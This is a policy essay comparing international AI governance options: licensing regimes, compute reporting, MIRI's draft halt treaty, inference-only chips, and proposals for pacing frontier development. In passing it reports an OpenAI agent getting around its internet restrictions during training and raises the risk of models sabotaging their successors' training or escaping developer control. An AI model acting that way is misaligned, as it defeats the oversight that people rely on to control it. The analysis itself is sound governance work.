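| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million |

A licence requirement for $7 million training runs would mostly affect companies, but one that covered $700 experiments would also burden graduate students. Some proposals would also reserve the largest permitted runs for a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such a laboratory, so its models would face the same audits as everyone else's.

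Researchers also disagree about what legal form an agreement should take. Some want a treaty with fixed obligations, and others prefer a framework convention, which sets out general aims first and leaves the details to later protocols. Sceptics think either would take too long and would rather build on voluntary standards and existing organisations. Voluntary standards can help prepare for licensing, but they don't give anyone the power to refuse a licence.

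### Cloud companies and chip sellers

An authority can only refuse a licence for a run it knows about. Most developers need somebody else's hardware, so both proposals enlist the companies that supply it. Scholefield and colleagues would have cloud providers check their customers' identities and report how much compute each one uses. They cite a scheme from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would also ask about a customer's staff and intended uses, much as banks do, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. Trager and colleagues' plan would go further and have providers turn away customers without a licence.

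Chip sellers would report whom they supply, so that regulators could learn of large data centres whose operators hadn't applied for a licence. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could keep a register of chips and their owners. It could then compare a state's account of its data centres with the record of chips bought by companies there.

International agreement seems especially worthwhile for duties on cloud providers. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses nine policy areas on criteria that include whether harms cross borders and whether companies can escape a rule by moving. It finds strong benefits from international action on compute providers and model evaluations, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. One likely reason is that a customer rejected by one cloud provider can rent from another abroad within minutes.

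This check is weakest for some of the largest developers. Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, so the operator reporting on the developer would be part of the same company. A regulator would need its own inspectors there. Smaller laboratories that rent their compute would face an independent check that their biggest competitors would not.

### Market access without the leading states

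Both plans work best if the United States and China take part, and Scholefield and colleagues say theirs needs them. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think other countries could start without them. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that states such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before deployment. The states could share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on a common position before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have backed creating an international AI agency.

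A condition set jointly by several countries would be much harder for a company to ignore than one set by a single country. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an adviser said that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause on his own, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

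Others think the coalition would pursue the wrong goal. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers don't control whether or how anyone builds frontier AI, and should compete at adapting it to their governments and economies. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates to shift their focus from global governance to these countries' national interests.

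Events in 2026 partly support the sceptics. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* describes the EU pressing Anthropic to give important European companies access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so they could secure their systems. Anthropic was willing, but the White House refused. A buyer that urgently wants a product can't easily threaten to keep it out. Like the AI Act, the proposal is also weak on models that are never for sale, although buyers could demand evidence about how a company had trained the ones it sold. It therefore seems better suited to spreading good testing practice than to controlling development.

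### Who can be trusted to say no?

A licensing authority needs staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that need licences. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that this prevents real enforcement, and objects to letting those companies help design the review. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, could happen without bribery, because officials would depend on the applicants for information and perhaps for their next job. Trager and colleagues suggest giving other interests seats on the board, as the Forest Stewardship Council does by dividing votes equally between environmental, social and economic members, but that would do little about the shortage of expertise.

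Governments can sometimes recruit the experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the country's AI Security Institute with attracting top technical staff for less than companies pay. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so a treaty that relied on it would also need new legislation. The American experience was worse. Ball writes that a new head of the government's testing centre, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job within days, and that other staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis over Mythos.

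Licensing could also entrench the largest companies, which Perault fears rules on development in general would do. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example threshold, and the risk at that level is greater than it looked in 2023 because many small companies can now do a training run of that size. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. The Cato Institute worries more that politicians could use prior approval to punish companies they dislike.

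An international scheme adds the risk that states will certify their own developers laxly. It would help to audit what regulators do as well as what the law says, and certified states could also check one another, as American aviation officials check other countries. The rules would be hardest to enforce against a leading AI power. A small country can lose access to American airports without much harm to American travellers. If the IAIO withdrew certification from the United States, however, the other members would have to give up many of the best models or ignore their own rules.

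American courts might stop the scheme earlier. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* warns that a licensing law could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects speech, the Fourteenth Amendment, and administrative law. Congress would probably have to act, because the president lacks clear authority to require vetting before release, a problem Ball discussed with Lawfare in May 2026.

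Ball's more fundamental objection is that prior approval above a compute threshold could turn into central planning. A general-purpose model can help with medicine, finance, law and warfare, so its risks depend on what people do with it. An authority that had to approve the model would end up judging those uses, and so deciding how much of the economy is allowed to change. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball doubts that a single body could understand so many kinds of risk or resist pressure from the AI industry and its opponents.

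The danger is real if a licence requires a model to be "safe" in general. It is smaller if the law lists a few catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or escape from the developer's control, and bars the authority from considering anything else. Mowshowitz favours a narrow regime like this that has formal procedures and covers only the largest models. Legislators could widen the list later, but that is a poor argument against writing one, because the informal system of 2026 gave officials broad discretion with no list at all.

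Ball proposes that the government license private oversight bodies rather than developers. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, the government would review these bodies' licences periodically but otherwise leave them largely free to choose their methods. They could probably hire experts more easily than a ministry can, and no single office would rule on every model. But if developers could choose between them, a body might be tempted to scrutinise models less strictly to win customers, much as a state might to attract laboratories.

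## How would a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development work?

Licensing works only if an authority can tell an acceptable project from an unacceptable one. People who favour a halt think nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI, so they would ban the work until somebody can. The most detailed plan is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, the source of the 10²⁴ FLOP cap and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

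MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would be justified even for governments that put the chance of extinction at only 10%, as many experts do, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

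### What the draft forbids and allows

Article I bans developing superintelligence. Nobody knows how much training that would take, so the article also bans work that "materially advances" towards it. In practice, the treaty would mostly limit the size of training runs. The costs in the table use Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, and the times assume 40% utilisation.

| Training run | Rule | Cost of the computing | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
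|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to $7,000 | Up to 18 days | Up to 4 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Up to $700,000 | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 hours |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Over $70,000 | Over 6 months | Over 42 minutes |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions | Over $700,000 | Over 5 years | Over 7 hours |

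The separate limit on post-training is there mainly to stop people from improving existing models much.

Today's largest training runs far exceed the cap. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they performed about 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 400 to 600 times the cap. The total is probably higher, since newer chips are faster. Some models that anyone can download also exceed the cap. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the cap allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap low, partly to allow for improvements in training methods.

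A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to give the treaty's technical authority its code, training data and an estimate of the compute needed. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the authority could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

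Running existing models and doing small training runs would stay legal. The authority could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for training runs above the cap. Improvements that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompts, also appear to be legal. OpenAI could keep selling Astra and improving the software around it, but it couldn't train a successor. Any further training run on Astra could use only about one five-thousandth of the compute used to train the original.

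This freedom depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thought in August 2026 that they were. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, he writes, governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters that could run it. A treaty signed once such a model existed would have to be much more intrusive.

Each state would have to move every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, to declared sites within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. It would need approval before moving chips between sites, and even a broken chip would count until the authority had certified its destruction. According to MIRI's *Summary*, chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close.

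### Members and outsiders

The United States and China would lead the coalition because neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up.

The two countries would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto the technical authority's decisions. In an emergency, the authority's director could change the compute limits for up to 30 days. Other states could join the treaty but would get a council seat only if the existing members agreed. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China disputes its status. The draft suggests that Taiwan could declare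 itself bound by the rules and accept inspections without signing.

A country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. MIRI argues in a post on countries outside the treaty that this would gradually weaken them, because chips wear out and become obsolete. Members might also ban imports of an outsider's AI services, so that its companies couldn't profit from avoiding the rules. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for compliance.

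If sanctions failed, Article XII would let members use narrow cyber or military attacks against a project to build superintelligence. They could do so only in an emergency or after trying the alternatives, and would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the project stopped. MIRI defends this clause by arguing that a frightened government might attack anyway, and that a treaty can at least offer it other options first. This argument is fairly convincing when the target is a small state with one suspicious data centre, but much less so when it is a nuclear-armed state, because bombing its data centre could start a war as terrible as some of the dangers the treaty is meant to prevent.

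To leave the treaty, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and help make sure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. But a government that wanted to leave in order to race to build it would have little reason to cooperate, so the clause is most useful as a warning to the other members.

### Why the draft restricts research

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers research on training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips, new ways to make those chips, and training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need. The authority would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would remain legal.

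The treaty would forbid member states, and anyone subject to their laws, to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world. An American professor who moved to a country outside the treaty to continue such work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them more expensive for other countries to hire.

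These are severe limits on scientific freedom, and the boundary would be hard to draw. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model to read medical scans using a tenth of the usual data. The same method might work on a chatbot. Officials would have to decide whether it improved general-purpose AI "significantly", and the researcher might not know their decision beforehand. An American court might also have doubts about a law that stops her from publishing.

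Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think these restrictions would directly affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, since few have the skills to advance frontier AI. Their better argument is that unrestricted research would lead to something worse, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. A government that wants neither could still choose a halt of a few years, accepting that it would become less effective over time. A halt lasting decades seems to require some limit on research, which is a good reason to think carefully before supporting such a long halt.

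### Two other designs

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty that would ban training AI with more than an agreed amount of compute worldwide and create an international consortium to do the most advanced research. The MIRI draft has no such laboratory at the start, and mentions a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for ending the halt. The difference reflects how dangerous each side thinks the work is. An international laboratory ends the race between companies, but it doesn't help much if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

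In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different approach, which they call a hardwired pause. As Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. As these became available, owners would retire the old chips, so nobody could use them to restart the AI race.

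Inference-only chips are possible because training a model requires calculating how each weight should change, while running it can leave the weights fixed. The chips would restrict the operations that only training needs. In one version, the manufacturer builds the weights of a single approved model into the circuits. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but few people want to buy them because a better model soon makes them obsolete, a problem that would mostly disappear during a pause.

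The hardwired pause addresses a weakness that Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their plan. Under the MIRI draft, large numbers of powerful chips would sit in monitored buildings, and a government that decided to break the treaty could start training on them at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The hardwired pause would provide part of that delay without giving up existing AI services.

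Stopping production should also be feasible, because so few companies make these chips and their parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes, for example, that no other company can match TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale.

Existing chips are a harder problem because replacing them would take years. Krueger (2026), another of the report's authors, estimates in the Fortune article *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of them. They could still miss nearly 10,000 for every 10 million H100-equivalents in the world. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s working together would reach MIRI's cap in about three days, but would need about four years to match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That level of control might therefore be enough to stop a secret project from overtaking today's best models, but not to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's.

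A rule that allows only inference also prevents useful training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this rule with checking that training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but lets some training continue. As a partial solution under the hardwired plan, the English version of the article, published by Mint, suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use the old chips for declared projects. These would need much the same supervision as the sites in MIRI's draft.

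### When would a halt end?

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once they had:

- a strong field of research on alignment, with a record of success over several years;
- established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

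Governments might add further conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement with a similar but shorter list of conditions: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

None of these conditions specifies who would decide that the world had met it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that share fell to 15%, governments eager to proceed could disagree with more nervous ones about whether that counted as consensus, and the published conditions wouldn't settle the question.

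The way the draft allocates power makes this vagueness dangerous in two ways. The halt could end, or the cap rise permanently, only if neither the United States nor China objected. Either could therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely by insisting that the evidence was inadequate, perhaps because it was behind and didn't want the gap to grow. Either could also withdraw on its own with 12 months' notice, and a government that thought it had met the conditions and that the other side was stalling would have a respectable excuse to do so. A clear condition would make it much easier to tell an honest disagreement from a pretext, though it wouldn't remove the incentive to leave.

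The halt could also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to end it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, which the treaty would forbid anyone to build. Ten years of success with today's models might prove little about their successors. To address this, the treaty's authority could raise the cap in small steps, each after researchers had passed tests agreed in advance. The draft already lets the authority change the cap and exempt safety research, so this wouldn't need a different kind of treaty. But each step would carry some risk, which people who expect the first serious mistake to be fatal will find hard to accept.

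Ending a pause on a fixed date avoids arguments about evidence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The researchers behind the hardwired pause talk about a pause of roughly ten years, though one of them, Krueger, calls for an indefinite moratorium in his article. A date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the problem has been solved, and both sides would spend the final year of the pause preparing to race.

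How long a halt needs to last depends partly on whether AI can help with alignment research. Some people at AI companies hope it can, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy, and making them stronger increases the danger. They think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for one lasting decades.

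A long halt may become less stable as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if both countries keep adding chips, a secret project can catch up with the most advanced AI more quickly each year. The other country then has less time to respond. The hardwired pause would reduce this problem by stopping the supply of chips that can train AI.

### Would progress jump afterwards?

A common objection is that a halt would only delay progress. Companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep having ideas, so AI would improve much faster after the halt than if nobody had stopped. People call this buildup of unused computing power an overhang. If a laboratory's number of chips doubled every year, it would have 32 times as many after a five-year halt.

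Surprisingly, a jump of this kind can reduce risk on some assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses for 12 months while its compute keeps growing. The model assumes that having a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it exists, and more so at higher capability. After the pause, the laboratory has more compute and so spends less time at each dangerous level on its way up. The change in its total exposure to danger is

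ΔH = δh − S

where δ is the length of the pause, h is the monthly danger of the system it holds in the meantime, and S is the exposure it later avoids by moving faster.

A pause at the very start adds 0.0282 to exposure but saves 0.201, a large net benefit for the laboratory. Spread over 12 months, the added exposure is a monthly danger of about 0.0024. The amount saved hardly depends on when the pause begins, so pausing stops being worthwhile when the monthly danger reaches about 0.017, roughly seven times as high. In the model this happens after 12.8 months, and pausing later than that does more harm than good. This fits MIRI's argument for stopping before anybody has trained a dangerous system.

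This only partly answers the objection, because the model assumes that the danger of each step forward rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If doubling the speed more than doubled the danger, for example because testers couldn't keep up, the rush after a pause could make things worse, as people who worry about an overhang believe. In the model, if compute doesn't grow, a pause that teaches nobody anything also just adds exposure. A hardwired pause would stop most of that growth, so it would have to be justified by what researchers and governments learned in the meantime.

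The jump also depends on how the halt ends. If governments raised the cap tenfold a year from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take about 2.7 years to get back to 5 × 10²⁶, however many chips had accumulated. Restrictions on research would also limit the stock of new ideas. The overhang is therefore mainly a worry if the treaty collapses, because nobody would then be raising the cap gradually, and the countries with the most chips could use them all immediately.

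### Medicine and money

Delay would also harm people who are ill now. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode on slowing AI, raises the question of how much even an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. MIRI's draft would allow specialised medical models, and existing models could keep helping scientists. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, because medicine may need general-purpose systems much better than today's.

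Suppose, using invented numbers, that more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, and that a halt delayed this by ten years. About 60 million people would die who would otherwise have been saved. If the halt also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, for a net gain of about 20 million lives. If it reduced the risk by only half as much, it would lose more lives than it saved. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt, while a serious chance that the treaty collapses would weaken it.

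Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Eichengreen and his co-authors reply that businesses could go on benefiting from inference. Companies have not yet found every use for existing models, but investors have paid for data centres partly because they expect much better ones. A halt could therefore leave plenty of useful AI in the economy and still ruin some of the companies that built it.

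### Who would hold the power?

Critics worry that a halt would give too much power to the states that enforce it, and the draft supports this concern. A French hospital that wanted to spend $10,000 on computing for a training run would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless it had an exemption. It would also have to show officials its code and give them supervised access to its training data. France would have no vote on the council that made the rules.

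The United States and China would also be hard to hold to account. The council would review military action under the treaty to decide whether it had been necessary and proportionate. Because the council would act by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers for authoritarian purposes, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That is a strong argument against an unrestricted race, but it doesn't show that two governments need this much control. The council could include more states from the beginning, and an independent court could review its decisions, though the council would then be slower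 in an emergency.

A halt would also protect the companies that are already ahead. Nobody could legally train a rival to Astra from scratch, because the cap is hundreds of times too low, so businesses would have to choose among the models that existed when the halt began. The Mint article on the hardwired pause warns that developers could become "privileged monopolists". Governments could regulate prices or force companies to license their models. Regulators are familiar with such work, but they would also need to make sure that companies didn't lobby to prolong the halt.

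### Does anybody want it?

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and they repeated this when a version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They think a crisis or a near miss could change that quickly, and that governments should have a text ready. Drafting one takes little work, so their advice is hard to object to.

American opinion has moved since then. Krueger writes that in the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 local or state ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry. He also points to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence. But Krueger runs an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, and people may have voted against data centres to avoid higher electricity costs. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, told Nautilus that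 political willingness was possibly the hardest part of the plan.

MIRI suggests that governments work toward its draft treaty in stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking its own chips. Next, senior officials would set up secure channels, and the two countries would notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The early steps would be useful even to a government that never intended to halt anything, because it would learn what its rival was building.

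## How would an agreement to slow development, without halting it, work?

Many people who worry about the speed of AI progress want companies to keep training better models, but slowly enough for safety research, computer security and the law to catch up. In 2026 people began calling this "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post for the nonprofit AI Futures Project, defines it as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction.

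An agreement to pace development lets a laboratory eventually train beyond any limit, but later than it otherwise would. A halt instead forbids training beyond a limit until somebody decides that the world has met certain conditions. Pacing therefore doesn't require governments to agree in advance on what would prove superintelligence safe, but it makes cheating harder to recognise. An inspector who finds a huge training run during a halt has found a violation. Under pacing the run may be legal, so the inspector has to work out whether the laboratory is improving its models too quickly.

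A slowdown could also be conditional, starting only if a company crossed a set threshold. The think tank IFP proposes setting such thresholds for the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as running existing models for customers.

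### A letter from inside the laboratories

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

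The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. It sets no date or capability threshold and commits no employer to anything. People who want a slowdown tomorrow and people who only want the option in five years could both sign it, which probably helps explain the number of signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the race in a comment to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepts that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress.

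### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Two things changed his mind: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

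1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

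The first step would not slow development, but it would make later promises to slow down easier to check. It is also the only step that companies have clearly committed to. Anthropic did so in the essay, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model.

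Even the first step has proved difficult. Amodei says evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depends on a company for that much money may hesitate to embarrass it.

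In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His most concrete idea for slowing development is a waiting period between training a model and using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

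The length of the wait matters a great deal. If a laboratory finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for only about an eighth of the time before its successor arrived, while a 90-day wait would keep it out for three-quarters. The laboratory could use its previous model in the meantime, so research would slow by less than these fractions suggest.

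Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours with a different idea. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit is closer to a halt than to slowing development, since it restricts how far companies may go as well as how fast.

### What companies have done on their own

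The voluntary pauses of 2026 give some idea of how much restraint to expect without a law. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Its post *Path to Astra* records that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

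The pause didn't solve the problem. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training, and the company paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement to restart in August, and it would also judge for itself when to restart after the September pause.

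Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and some riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Amodei later postponed pre-training of the next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. He says no incident prompted this delay, which makes it better evidence of restraint than the summer suspension. Anthropic also paused launches of new frontier models. UA.News reports that it moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time.

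Six weeks is a long time for a company whose American rivals are only a few months behind. This shows that a leading laboratory will sometimes accept a real disadvantage, but not that others will follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic's own rules show how competition limits this kind of restraint. Until February 2026, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The November delay is consistent with this policy, because Anthropic was doing well at the time. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026)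 describes it as winning the race. Nobody has yet seen what the company would do about a dangerous model if it were behind.

Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei doesn't really disagree, since he writes that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Companies that are each afraid to slow down alone could agree to slow down together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an early scheme in which development would pause if a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. But such an agreement may be illegal under American antitrust law.

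The law firm Holland & Knight explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means that the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. These include price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to limit output. A court could regard a joint promise to slow AI progress as a limit on output, in which case the companies probably couldn't defend it on safety grounds.

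Companies would face less antitrust risk if they agreed only to fund safety research together and each set its own development schedule. But that agreement would not commit them to slowing down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some protection from antitrust law, but the law firm Holland & Knight thinks existing exemptions would only partly cover an agreement to slow development. That seems right, because an agreement to do less research does not fit easily under a law meant to protect joint research.

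Amodei suggests that the government could mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. Congress could also exempt agreements to slow development from antitrust law. A promise by federal officials not to sue would be weaker, because private plaintiffs could still bring cases and the next administration could reverse it. An American exemption wouldn't protect the companies from European competition authorities.

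Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In a broader argument about Amodei's plan, Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) says that a company that accepts a costly restriction gains an advantage if the government then imposes it on rivals that hadn't accepted it.

This criticism is more persuasive for some rules than for others. A small company would find it much harder than Anthropic to pay for permanent evaluators. But a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier mostly restricts the leaders and gives everybody else a chance to catch up. An exemption would also carry less risk of a cartel if it covered only limits that a public agency had approved and excluded any discussion of prices or customers. The simplest remedy is a law that orders every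 frontier company to slow down, since the companies then wouldn't have to agree on anything. Amodei himself calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development.

### Four ways for a government to set the pace

Lifland and colleagues suggest four forms a law to slow AI development could take, and stress that their ideas are tentative. Their quickest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for customer inference. This short halt is intended to give officials time to set up something better.

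The next option would ration computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, with outside auditors checking the records. If it had 100,000 chips, only 5,000 would remain for making its models more capable. A company might try to pass off ordinary research as safety work, so Lifland and colleagues would require it to publish the results and nearly all the code. Competitors would then get for free any improvement the company had paid for. Lifland and colleagues admit that companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. They would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the system worked.

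Alternatively, the government could restrict which models may help with AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much stronger version of Amodei's waiting period. At one new model every 120 days, a laboratory's research would rely on a model at least two generations old. A new model would also have less opportunity to sabotage the training of its successor. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself should find this rule easy to accept, because on their view it would slow progress only slightly. But auditors would have to decide when a model was doing AI research, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary programming.

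Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the law would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company could develop AI quickly when it had good evidence of safety, or earn more freedom by using safer methods. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

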